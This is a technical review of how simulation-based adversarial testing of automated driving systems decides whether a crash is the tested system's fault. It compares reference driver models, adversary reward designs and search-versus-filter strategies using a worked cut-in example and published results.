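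Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, judged whether a collision was avoidable by visibility instead of a rerun. They called it avoidable if the other car was within range of both the camera and the laser scanner for at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last 3 s. This suited their tests, in which cars drove through junctions at about 3 m/s. But a car can be visible and still leave too little time to avoid it. The car that cuts in at 3 m may have been in full view in the next lane for much longer than 3 s. A collision would also not count as avoidable if the other car was out of view only because the system's sensors pointed the wrong way.

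### Six standards for one cut-in

The table applies these standards to the cut-in crashes, again with every gap from 1 to 60 m equally likely. The RSS driver and the competent and careful driver both start reacting when the other car enters the lane, and the RSS driver holds its speed until it brakes.

| Standard | Gaps at which the crash counts | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Contact geometry, front contact | all below 17.3 m | 100% |
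| Any escape in the last 2 s | all below 17.3 m | 100% |
| Instant braking once the car is in the lane | 5.3 to 17.3 m | 73% |
| RSS proper response | 10.4 to 17.3 m | 42% |
| Driver with a 0.75 s reaction | 11.3 to 17.3 m | 37% |
| Competent and careful driver model | 15.7 to 17.3 m | 10% |

The same software has ten times as many attributable failures under the strictest standards as under the most lenient one. As with distance thresholds, failure counts are comparable only if they use the same standard and parameters. The crashes just below 17.3 m count as failures under all six standards, so the case for calling them defects is strongest.

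### When the other cars cannot react

Many simulators replay recorded traffic. Every car except the ego vehicle (the one being tested) repeats its original path and speed, even if the ego vehicle is not where it was in the recording. If the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the person in the recording did, the car behind can run into it.

*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by rebuilding 55 recorded scenes as three-dimensional simulations and testing four neural driving models with both replayed and reactive traffic. A reactive car followed its recorded path but braked when the ego vehicle or another car blocked it. The ego vehicle was counted at fault in a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table shows how many of 656 paired runs contained each kind of collision.

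| Driving model | At fault, replayed | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault. In the replayed runs, 98% of these collisions were rear-end, and only 6% happened after the ego vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s². This is strong evidence that most of them happened because replayed vehicles don't react to the ego vehicle. A search that only counted collisions in replayed traffic would use much of its search budget on them.

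The number of at-fault collisions rose from 113 in replay to 139 in reactive mode. This is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that replay undercounts the collisions the ego vehicle causes. The rise is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10. The reactive mode can also add cars when traffic is thin, which gives the ego vehicle more to hit.

The simple contact rule classified the replay collisions correctly without any rerun. But it would have classified a collision the same way if the driving model had slowed down for no reason and caused a real pile-up. Reactive traffic doesn't settle such cases either, because the simulated follower may brake more reliably than a person would. The researchers did not compare its reactions with real driving.

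Flaws in the simulator's camera images can also cause a collision. The images get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded route, so the researchers trusted them only within 2 or 3 m of the route and up to 10° off its heading. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened within those limits. In the rest, the driving model may have reacted to a flaw in the image.

Reruns can also use either fixed or reactive traffic. Holding the other car to its original path, as in the Regulation 157 procedure, is reasonable for a cut-in, because drivers seldom adjust to a car behind them. But if the reference driver brakes and a replayed car hits it from behind, the program may wrongly classify the original crash as unpreventable. Nishiyama and colleagues let the other cars react, which avoids these false rear-end collisions. However, a reactive car may also give way when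 it originally didn't, and the ego vehicle then avoids a crash in an easier situation than the original.

### Do reference drivers behave like people?

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both Regulation 157 driver models on 38 real near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in the United States. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video, removed the human driver's braking and let each model drive instead. When the driver did not react, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

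| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 at most |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model crashed in three events where ordinary drivers had not. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. The model has a fixed reaction time and doesn't account for sideways speed, so it can't respond faster to a more urgent threat. Using the model as the standard for fault would excuse a tested system for crashes that real drivers avoid.

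The fuzzy safety model has the opposite weakness, which is braking too early. In five events it braked more than 2 s before the human did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues describe how this could make the standard too strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly within its lane, then swerves out of it a second or two later. The model brakes at the drift, so it has already slowed down by the time the car swerves. A careful person would have ignored the drift and might have crashed, but the rerun labels the crash preventable.

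The study can't show how often that happens, because it included only events that people survived, and testing it would require recorded crashes. The sample was also small and young, with 66% of the drivers under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. The researchers excluded drivers whose distraction contributed to the event, but they still think the group was closer to average than to "competent and careful". If so, a good reference driver should brake somewhat earlier than these people did, which makes the competent and careful model's late braking look worse and the fuzzy model's early braking look a little better.

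Simplified scenarios can hide such differences. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises Regulation 157 for fixing the parameters of its three scenario types without further examination, and compares the driver models on recorded events and on simplified versions of those events. A lane change at constant sideways speed leaves out the early drift and sudden swerve that made the two models differ from people.

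### Steering and earlier mistakes

Both Regulation 157 models can only brake, and Olleja and colleagues left out events in which the human steered away. Leaving out steering makes no difference in the cut-in, because steering clear takes more distance than braking. If a car can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² and needs to move 1.8 m to clear the other car, steering takes 1.1 s. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by 8.8 m in that time, whereas braking needs only 5.3 m.

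At higher closing speeds, steering around an obstacle takes less distance than braking, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while steering distance grows in proportion to it. Suppose a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary one, which the ego vehicle is approaching at 20 m/s. Including a 0.75 s reaction, a driver needs 48 m to stop by braking at 6 m/s², but 37 m to steer around the stationary car. If the next lane is free, a reference driver that can only brake therefore wrongly labels a crash unpreventable whenever the stationary car is revealed between 37 and 48 m ahead. Under the same assumptions, the braking and steering distances are equal at about 13 m/s.

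A reference driver also starts in whatever situation the tested system created before the danger appeared. Suppose the speed limit is 20 m/s, but the tested system is driving at 25 m/s when another car cuts in 20 m ahead. The closing speed is 13 m/s, and the tested system crashes. A reference driver who takes over at 25 m/s needs 13 × 0.75 + 13²/(2 × 6) = 23.8 m and also crashes, so the rerun labels the collision unpreventable. Yet even the tested system would have avoided the collision if it had been driving at the speed limit. Following another car too closely creates the same problem. A developer who relies on reruns therefore also needs rules for speed and following distance, checked from the start of the trace.

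## How can fault be written into the search objective?

The simplest way to include fault is to reward the adversary only for crashes that the tested system caused. On its own, this reward gives the search little guidance until it finds such a crash. Some designs therefore add a quantity that changes before the crash, such as how long the tested system behaved improperly or how much room it had to escape. Others leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the adversary may do.

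### Rewards and penalties for the adversary

In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained one car on a simulated three-lane highway to make a learned driving policy crash. Under their rules, the rear car was usually responsible, unless a car changing lanes hit one in the lane it was entering. The reward depended on which car was responsible and whether that car tried to avoid the crash by braking hard or abandoning its lane change. The program checked for this by simulating one further step without carrying it out.

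| Responsible car | Tried to avoid the crash? | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tested system | no | +1 |
| Tested system | yes | +0.5 |
| Other car | yes | −0.5 |
| Other car | no | −1 |

In a million runs in the ten-car setting, the tested policy caused 51 crashes without the adversary and 1,172 with it. In another 657 crashes with the adversary present, the other car was responsible but tried to avoid the collision. The reward may have encouraged these crashes, because the adversary loses 0.5 points for each one but a full point if the tested car drives out of its neighbourhood.

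This reward also ranks the cut-in crashes in the wrong order. If the other car has cleared the lane marking before contact, the ego vehicle is the rear car and therefore responsible. At a gap of 16 m, the ego vehicle is already braking when it hits, so the adversary earns 0.5. At 3 m, it has no time to brake, so the adversary earns 1 for a crash that nobody could have avoided.

In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) judged the adversaries' conduct rather than the crash itself. Adversaries earned 10 points when the tested system collided with anything. They lost 10.5 points for harsh acceleration or a lane change, so a crash that required even one lane change gave them a net loss of half a point. A small extra reward based on distance sped up training.

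The adversaries learned to cooperate. In one pattern, one car drove ahead of the tested system and another beside it, and the tested system crashed while trying to overtake between them. On the highway, one learned policy crashed in 14% of runs with one adversary and 58% with three, while another crashed in 1.9% and 3.7%.

Liu and colleagues count all these crashes as the tested system's responsibility, but an adversary can drive calmly and still be at fault. For example, an adversary that holds its speed and hits a slower ego vehicle from behind also receives 10 points. The penalty also removes any incentive to cut in, even for the cut-in at 16 m that would reveal the slow reaction.

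### Counting improper time steps

Corso and colleagues put fault into the adaptive stress testing (AST) reward by using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to classify the car's behaviour at each time step. Let f be the share of steps at which the car behaved improperly. A crash counts as a failure only if f exceeds a chosen threshold. The reward also uses f in place of the remaining distance, so a run that ends without such a failure receives −10,000 − 1,000 × f. The rest of the reward is unchanged.

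The minus sign before 1,000 × f is probably a misprint. Corso and colleagues explain that a larger share of improper steps should mean a collision is more likely, but the printed formula gives such a run a lower reward. With a plus sign, the term would lead the search toward improper driving.

For the crosswalk scenario with one pedestrian, they trained one adversary with the original reward and another with the RSS version, sampled 1,000 runs from each and kept those that ended in a collision. In a typical collision under the original reward, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it slowed down. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, errors in the car's measurements kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

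The reward changed the kind of failure the search found. But the reward and the evaluation used the same RSS rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether the car would also be at fault under an independent standard. The experiment also set the RSS response time to zero, which suited a simulated car with no built-in delay but would be too strict for a real one.

The share f also gives little guidance early in a search. Corso and colleagues point out that an action is improper under RSS only when a collision is already imminent, so f is zero in every run that stays well clear of danger.

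The value of f also does not show whether the improper behaviour caused the crash. With the RSS values Hasuo cites, a driver in the cut-in must start braking within 0.3 s. The tested system waits 1.5 s, so it behaves improperly from 0.3 s until it brakes or crashes.

| Gap | Time until impact | Improper time | Share f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 2.17 s | 1.2 s | 55% |
| 5 m | 0.63 s | 0.33 s | 52% |
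| 3 m | 0.38 s | 0.08 s | 20% |

A threshold of 25% excludes the 3 m crash but keeps the 5 m one, which even instant braking could not have prevented. The share f also depends on when the recording starts. If it starts 5 s before the cut-in, f for the 16 m crash falls to 17%, and that crash no longer counts. Counting seconds instead of a share would remove this effect.

In a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues rewarded the search for finding crashes that differed from earlier ones, and did not include fault in the reward. With the original reward, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian coming too close to a car that had stopped. With the diversity reward, 15 were of that kind, while in four the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian and in six the second car followed too closely. A search can therefore find some of the tested system's mistakes without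 measuring fault, if it is rewarded for finding different kinds of failure.

### Restricting the adversary

The score in *AdvFuzz* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) has no fault term. The researchers controlled the other cars with behaviour trees, small decision programs that choose a manoeuvre from the ego vehicle's position. An adversary slows down if the ego vehicle is behind it, and speeds up to get ahead if the ego vehicle is in front in the next lane. To change lanes, it drives straight for a stretch, then follows a smooth curve at a speed chosen to bring the two cars together.

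A genetic algorithm picked the starting positions and the weather, favouring scenarios in which the ego vehicle came close to another car or a forbidden lane marking, or stopped short of its destination. Afterwards, a program removed crashes in which the ego vehicle had stayed in its own lane and the other car had either hit it from behind or was still changing lanes.

Lu and colleagues ran each method for 12 hours against Apollo 8.0 on a two-lane road and averaged the results over three repetitions. NSGAII-DT and AutoFuzz are earlier search methods.

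| Method | Violations | Caused by the tested system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFuzz | 540 | 470 | 87% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 260 | 37 | 14% |
| NSGAII-DT | 211 | 13 | 6% |
| AutoFuzz | 163 | 28 | 17% |
| Random | 92 | 5 | 5% |

On a four-lane highway, the share for AdvFuzz was lower, at 233 of 340 violations, or 69%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the program judged AdvFuzz's crashes while two of the researchers judged the others by hand. That is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 470 against 37. A bigger concern is that once an adversary has completed its lane change, a collision with its rear counts against the tested system, however short the gap was. Some of the 470 violations may therefore resemble the 3 m cut-in.

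Other designs use similar limits. *MARL-OT* (2025) gives the surrounding cars four fixed action patterns, chosen to make violations by the ego vehicle more likely. *KG-ASG* (2026) uses several adversaries but lets only one of them collide with the ego vehicle, so it's clear whose behaviour to judge.

### Grading how avoidable a crash was

A measure of avoidability can give different scores to different crashes, as well as to different near misses. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021) counted the ways the ego vehicle could avoid a crash. Their program finds all positions on a half-metre grid that the ego vehicle could reach in the next half second. It removes those that are off the road or overlap another car, then repeats both steps from each remaining position until the end of the scenario.

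If 40 paths stay on the road and four of them avoid a collision, 90% of the paths are unsafe. The program also measures how much steering, braking and acceleration the safe paths require, and how narrow they are. To measure narrowness, it finds the point on each safe path with the fewest ways to continue, averages those counts over all safe paths and takes the inverse. A value of 1 means that every safe path has a moment with only one way forward.

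Ghodsi and colleagues ranked finished scenarios by these measures, while the adversaries only tried to get closer to the ego vehicle. Their 630 simulations produced 208 crashes, more than 90% of which were avoidable about two seconds before impact. The hardest example they describe had one adversary ahead of the ego vehicle and another behind.

The ranking would need some changes before it could guide a search. The total score scales each measure by its range across the set of scenarios, so adding a scenario can change the scores of all the others. A search would need fixed ranges. It would also need a lower limit on the number of safe paths, or it would keep removing them until the crash was unavoidable.

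Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, put such a limit directly into the objective. Every half second, the adversary chooses from the 20 movements that a model of ordinary traffic considers most likely. A neural network trained on 300,000 recorded interactions estimates a value V, which is zero or less if some way of driving would still let the ego vehicle escape. The adversary picks the movement with the lowest loss:

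- the distance between the two cars, if V ≤ 0;
- V + 50, if V > 0.

The adversary therefore moves closer as long as an escape exists, and otherwise tries to restore one. This should remove most unavoidable crashes if the network's estimates are right, but it can also prevent crashes that the tested system's own mistakes would have caused. In the 16 m cut-in, the ego vehicle does nothing for the first 1.33 s. By then the gap is down to 5.3 m, and any further delay makes the crash unavoidable. The adversary would then speed up, if one of its 20 movements allowed it, and could prevent the crash despite the ego vehicle's slow reaction. Checking for an escape only when the danger begins would avoid this problem.

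The near-miss cost that Tuncali and Fainekos (2019) proposed in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* needs no estimate of possible escapes. The search minimises

(1 + s)(v² + TTC²),

where s is the share of the vehicle's side involved in the impact, v is the relative speed at impact and TTC is the lowest time to collision in the run. In a crash, TTC is zero. In a near miss, the program takes s and v from the collision that would have followed if both cars had continued unchanged from the moment of lowest TTC. The lowest costs go to slow, glancing collisions and to near misses that almost became one.

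In the cut-in, the cars overlap fully, so s = 1.

| Gap | v | Lowest TTC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 8 m/s | 3.5 s | 153 |
| 20 m | 5.7 m/s | 0.94 s | 66 |
| 17.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 m | 4 m/s | 0 | 32 |
| 3 m | 8 m/s | 0 | 128 |

Near the boundary, the cost rises by about 24 per metre on both sides, so a search that minimises it reaches 17.3 m from either direction. But the minimum is at the tested system's limit whether or not that limit is a defect. If the system reacted in 0.5 s, its limit would be 9.3 m and the search would settle there, although a driver with a 0.75 s reaction time would also crash at that gap.

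The search can miss the minimum of even a well-shaped cost function. In one test, Tuncali and Fainekos placed three other cars between the adversary and the ego vehicle. A standard optimiser caused the ego vehicle to collide in only 2 of 100 runs, because the adversary usually headed straight for it and hit a car in between. A second method, which grew a tree of partial simulations and favoured unexplored situations, caused collisions in 11 of 100 runs. On an open road the optimiser reached lower cost values on average, so Tuncali and Fainekos suggest using the tree to find promising regions and the optimiser to refine them.

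### A continuous fault score for the cut-in

None of these objectives rises steadily toward the crashes that a reference driver would have avoided. The cut-in is simple enough to illustrate one that does. The tested system crashes below 17.3 m, and a driver with a 0.75 s reaction crashes below 11.3 m. Attributable failures lie between the two, which suggests the score

F(g) = min(17.3 − g, g − 11.3).

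The score is the minimum of two terms: the distance by which the tested system falls short of avoiding the crash, and the distance the reference driver has to spare. As in signal temporal logic, the minimum is positive only if both terms are positive.

| Gap | 17.3 − g | g − 11.3 | Fault score | Attributable failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | −22.7 | 28.7 | −22.7 | no |
| 20 m | −2.7 | 8.7 | −2.7 | no |
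| 16 m | 1.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | yes |
| 14.3 m | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 8 m | 9.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | no |
| 3 m | 14.3 | −8.3 | −8.3 | no |

A search that had tried only gaps of 40, 20, 8 and 3 m would have four identical "no" labels, which give no indication of where to try next. The fault score ranks 20 and 8 m highest, so the next proposals fall near or between them, where the attributable failures are. Adding the two terms instead of taking the minimum would remove this ranking, because their sum is 6 at every gap.

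A program can calculate both terms from simulations without knowing the two boundaries in advance. For the tested system, the term is minus the closest approach if there is no contact, and v²/12 if there is a crash at relative speed v. The latter is the extra distance needed to lose that speed when braking at 6 m/s². At a gap of 16 m, the impact speed of 4 m/s gives 16/12 = 1.3 m, as in the table. The reference driver's term is calculated the same way with the signs reversed. The result matches the formula down to a gap of 6 m. Below that, the reference driver hits the other car before braking, so the score stays at −5.3 and no longer guides the search.

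The peak at 14.3 m is the crash furthest from both boundaries, so small errors in the simulator or the driver model are least likely to change its label. It is not the most severe crash or the most common one. A search that only climbed to the peak would return many near-copies of the same failure, so it would also need a reward for diversity. With more than one type of manoeuvre, there could be several peaks.

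*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines the same target, a crash that happens with the tested system but not with a reference driver. However, its published reward has no term for fault. It rewards the adversary for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle and penalizes it for taking longer. A rerun with the fuzzy safety model then determines whether each crash counts.

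In Xiao and colleagues' tests in city traffic, 88.7% of 408 crashes were attributed to the tested system. The adversary started from a model of recorded traffic that could represent several plausible movements at once. With a simpler, one-component model, the share fell to 45%, although of only about 60 crashes. Realistic movement seems to explain much of the high share, so a search may not need an explicit fault term to find attributable failures.

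### What a fault score costs

A score based on a reference driver needs a second simulation. The SimFusion cut-in experiments had time for about 320 runs, which would cover only 160 scenarios if each needed a rerun of the same length. The program can save time by rerunning only the scenarios that end in a crash, because when the tested system avoids contact, the first term is negative and the scenario can't be an attributable failure whatever the reference driver does. If 28% of scenarios crash, as in the cut-in experiments, 320 runs cover about 250 scenarios.

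The rerun can also take much less computation than the original. Xiao and colleagues keep the ego vehicle on its recorded path and change only its speed, which requires neither the driving software nor simulated camera images. This method can test whether braking would have prevented a crash, but not whether steering would have. They found a lower share of attributable crashes at roundabouts, 57.5%, where braking along a fixed path resolves fewer conflicts.

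*Teach-to-Crash* avoids the rerun altogether. Its test calls a collision avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m.

At 20 m/s, that distance is 32.3 m. If there is no free space to the side, the test misclassifies both cut-ins. In the 16 m cut-in, the other car is in the lane and closer than 32.3 m throughout the last two seconds, so the crash counts as unavoidable. In the 3 m cut-in, the two seconds begin before the other car enters the lane, when the road ahead is clear, so the crash counts as avoidable. The researchers call their avoidability rate weak evidence of a correctable fault, and a search that optimised it could do worse than one that ignored fault.

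The reference driver also determines which scenarios the search favors. If the competent and careful driver model starts reacting when the other car enters the lane, it needs 15.7 m to avoid a crash. The score's peak then moves from 14.3 to 16.5 m, and the crash at 14.3 m no longer counts as a fault. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) replaces the fixed reference with a learned teacher, which proposes scenarios that it can solve but that challenge a student. Both keep learning, so the standard changes, which is useful for training but makes test results from different months hard to compare.

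An error in the reference driver does more harm in a search objective than in an occasional check, because the search looks for whatever raises the score. The fuzzy safety model, for example, sometimes brakes for a slight drift that a careful person would ignore. Suppose an adversary drifts before it cuts in, which makes the reference driver react half a second earlier but doesn't change how the tested system behaves. The reference driver then needs only 7.3 m instead of 11.3 m, and the highest possible score rises from 3 to 5. The search will therefore favor scenarios with the drift, and many of the crashes it finds will count as "attributable" because the driver model brakes early.

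A second driver model not used in the search can reveal some of these cases. Xiao and colleagues also checked their crashes against RSS and a Japanese model of a competent driver. 73.8% of the crashes counted against the tested system under all three standards, and about one in seven counted against it under the fuzzy model but not under at least one of the other two.

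## Is it better to search for fault, or to search for danger and sort by fault afterwards?

It is usually better to start by searching for danger and sorting the traces by fault afterwards, as long as a fair share of the crashes count against the tested system. If hardly any do, the search itself has to account for fault or avoidability. Direct evidence is limited. Two studies from 2020 tried both approaches and got conflicting results.

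### Steering by danger found more RSS violations

In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos tested a driving controller in 10 s simulations of a three-lane highway with two other cars. They varied the starting positions, the speeds and the other cars' manoeuvres, and scored every trace against two rules written in signal temporal logic.

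The collision rule required the ego vehicle to keep a minimum distance from the other cars. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule covered only how the ego vehicle responded once a gap became unsafe. For the first 0.5 s, the vehicle could not accelerate at more than 4.5 m/s², and after that it had to brake at 4 m/s² or more. Similar limits applied to sideways movement.

One set of scenarios was drawn at random. The other two were generated by simulated annealing, which minimised the robustness of the collision rule for one set and of the RSS rule for the other.

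| How scenarios were chosen | Runs | Broke the RSS rule | Broke the collision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 229 (23%) | 594 (59%) |
| Steered by the collision rule | 1,000 | 594 (59%) | 980 (98%) |
| Steered by the RSS rule | 350 | 58 (17%) | 300 (86%) |

A search guided by the collision rule took an average of 1.7 simulations to find one RSS violation, compared with 4.4 for random testing and 6.0 for a search guided by the RSS rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that screening random tests can take longer than using the optimiser, but their random tests found more RSS violations per simulation than the search guided by the RSS rule.

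The next table shows how the two rules overlapped.

| | Random | Steered by the collision rule | Steered by the RSS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke both rules | 210 | 574 | 57 |
| Broke only the collision rule | 384 | 406 | 243 |
| Broke only the RSS rule | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Broke neither | 387 | 0 | 49 |

A developer who used the RSS rule as a filter would discard 406 of the 980 dangerous traces from the second search. The filter should also cover the traces that passed the collision rule, since 20 of those contained an improper response. Filtering requires no extra simulation because the program can check RSS on stored traces.

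Danger alone doesn't explain the result. The search steered by RSS also produced mostly dangerous traces, but only 19% of its collision-rule violations also broke the RSS rule. The share was 35% in the random set and 59% in the search steered by the collision rule.

The kind of violation in each set is a better clue. For every RSS violation, the researchers recorded which condition the ego vehicle had missed by the largest margin. The limit on forward acceleration accounted for 33 of 229 violations in the random set and 35 of 58 in the search steered by RSS. The search tripled the rate of this violation, from 3.3% to 10% of runs, while the rate of all the others together fell from 19.6% to 6.6%. It seems to have found one way to lower the score and kept using it, which is a known risk when a combined rule reports only one margin at a time. The violation may not be very interesting, either.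 In one random test that the researchers examined, the ego vehicle accelerated hard at the start, before it had detected the car ahead.

### How far to trust the comparison

The search steered by RSS had 350 runs, while the other had 1,000. To match the other search's 594 violations, the RSS search would have needed 536 more in another 650 runs, a rate of 82%. That seems unlikely, but annealing often improves late, as the temperature falls. Comparing only the first 350 runs of each search would be fairer, but the paper doesn't give those counts.

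Hekmatnejad and colleagues report only one search of each kind, both on the same controller. Consecutive scenarios in simulated annealing resemble each other, so 350 of them provide less information than 350 independent tests. With a different starting point, the RSS search might have found a different violation.

They also chose the RSS parameters for demonstration. They assumed the front car would brake at no more than 2.5 m/s², which is less than the 4 m/s² they required of the ego vehicle. Their values give a safe distance of 43.6 m in the cut-in, but it would be 63.4 m if the front car could brake at 8 m/s². Their rule therefore began to apply to the ego vehicle later than a realistic one would.

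In the text, any contact violates the collision rule, but the printed formula counts a violation only when the ego vehicle is close to both other cars at once. If the program used that formula, the search may have boxed the ego vehicle in, which would create many situations that demand a quick response.

The collision rule gives 406 passes and 594 fails in the random set, and the RSS rule gives the same counts in the search steered by the collision rule. The counts add up in both places, so the match may be chance, but it is worth checking against the original data because a copying error could change the main result.

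Finally, a car can break the RSS rule without causing an avoidable crash. In one of their examples, another car turns in unsafely just ahead. If the ego vehicle is going too fast to brake in time, the trace counts as a useful test, even though a careful driver might also have crashed.

The experiment is decent evidence that a fault score can do worse than random sampling when it guides the search poorly, but it is much weaker evidence about fault scores that guide the search better.

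### When the filter comes too late

Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested an industrial path planner that lists possible paths, scores each with a weighted cost function and chooses the lowest-scoring one. They called a collision avoidable if the planner would have avoided it with different weights.

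Calò and colleagues' sequential method, which follows industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then for weights that prevent it. Their combined method searches for both together. It found more avoidable collisions, including some where the sequential method found none. They explain that the sequential method's first stage may end in a collision so severe that no weights can prevent it.

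*Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, a poster by the same group (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020), states the two objectives of the combined search, which are to maximise the difference in danger between the original and reconfigured planners and to keep the change in weights small.

The cut-in scenario shows why a difference can guide a search well. Suppose the tested system reacts in 1.5 s, the alternative version reacts in 0.75 s, and we measure danger by impact speed.

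| Gap | Impact speed, tested system | Impact speed, alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 m | 4 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s |
| 12 m | 8 m/s | 0 | 8 m/s |
| 8 m | 8 m/s | 6.3 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 3 m | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 0 |

Impact speed alone ranks the 3 m crash as high as the 12 m one. The difference in impact speed between the original and quicker versions peaks near 12 m and falls to zero where the quicker version would do no better. This difference also gives no guidance above 17.3 m, so the search still needs a distance measure or chance to find its first crash.

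The two studies probably disagree partly because their fault scores differ in quality. The difference in danger compares two runs on the same scale, whereas the RSS rule combines margins in metres with margins in m/s².

Another likely reason is that Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked every trace, including the milder ones that the search produced on its way to the worst. Suppose a search for short distances tries gaps of 40, 20, 16, 9 and 2 m in the cut-in. A filter based on the driver with the 0.75 s reaction time finds the attributable failure at 16 m if it checks all five traces, but finds nothing if it checks only the last. Keeping every trace is therefore an easy way to avoid part of the problem that Calò and colleagues describe.

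A crash that counts as avoidable under their definition doesn't always lead to a useful repair. According to the poster, new weights may prevent that one collision and no others. The group later searched for weights that prevent several collisions at once.

### CARS steers by danger

Both of those studies tested older software. The most detailed recent evidence comes from CARS, the 2026 method in which Xiao and colleagues train an adversary and then rerun its crashes with a reference driver. They describe CARS as optimising the adversary for collisions that count against the tested system, although the printed reward has no term for fault:

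R = w₁ × progress toward the ego vehicle + w₂ × sideways closeness + w₃ × sideways closing + collision bonus − time penalty.

Unless the program contains a term that the paper leaves out, CARS steers by danger and filters by fault.

The reward could still favour avoidable crashes indirectly. The adversary earns reward for approaching over several steps, and a gradual approach gives a careful driver time to brake, although the time penalty discourages gradual approaches.

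Xiao and colleagues applied the same fault checks to crashes from three other methods in city traffic. SafeSim uses a diffusion model of traffic, Bezier-CAT steers the adversary along a curve that intercepts the ego vehicle, and STRIVE alters recorded scenes with a learned traffic model. The table shows the percentage of crashes that each reference model would have avoided.

| Method | Fuzzy safety model | Japanese driver model | RSS | Attributable crashes, fuzzy model |
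|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 362 |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 13 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 121 |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 30 |

The fuzzy model would discard 11% of the crashes from CARS and 93% of those from STRIVE. Some of these shares are based on small counts. SafeSim's 13 attributable crashes imply a total of only 29, so the 95% interval for its attributable share is about 28% to 62%. These are also shares of crashes, so they don't show how many simulations each method needed to produce a crash.

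Realistic movement probably explains much of the gap. The CARS adversary exceeded the limits on acceleration or jerk in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13% for SafeSim, 36% for STRIVE and 73% for Bezier-CAT. With the simpler movement model, which halved CARS's attributable share, its adversary exceeded the limits in 27% of time steps. Both versions used the same reward, so a developer can greatly reduce the share of scenarios that the fault filter discards without searching for fault.

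The choice of fault standard also affects which crashes count. Of the CARS crashes, 73.8% counted under all three reference models, and almost a quarter counted under some models but not others. A developer who filters crashes after the search can change the standard and rerun the stored crashes, while one who steered the search by one of the models would have to search again.

Under the fuzzy model, 76.4% of crashes were attributable on Chinese highways, compared with 57.5% at the roundabout. Xiao and colleagues argue that such figures are lower bounds, because any crash their reference driver avoids by braking is avoidable by at least one driver.

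The rerun formula, as printed, weakens that argument. It subtracts the reference driver's braking from the speed that the tested system drove. If the tested system was braking at 3 m/s² and the reference driver brakes at 6 m/s², the car in the rerun slows at 9 m/s², which is harder than the reference driver is allowed to brake. Some unavoidable crashes could then look avoidable. The UN Regulation 157 procedure prevents this by first removing the tested system's own reaction. The same formula applied to all four methods, so it is less likely to explain the differences between them.

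### Why STRIVE scores 87% on one test and 7% on another

The low figure for STRIVE seems odd given the results in the paper that introduced it, *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022). STRIVE starts from a recorded traffic scene and adjusts the other cars' paths to bring one of them close to the ego vehicle, while a learned model keeps their behaviour plausible. A second optimisation then keeps those paths fixed and looks for a route on which the ego vehicle avoids a collision. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario.

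| Planner | Altered scenes that ended in a collision | Collisions with an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based planner | 27.4% | 86.8% |

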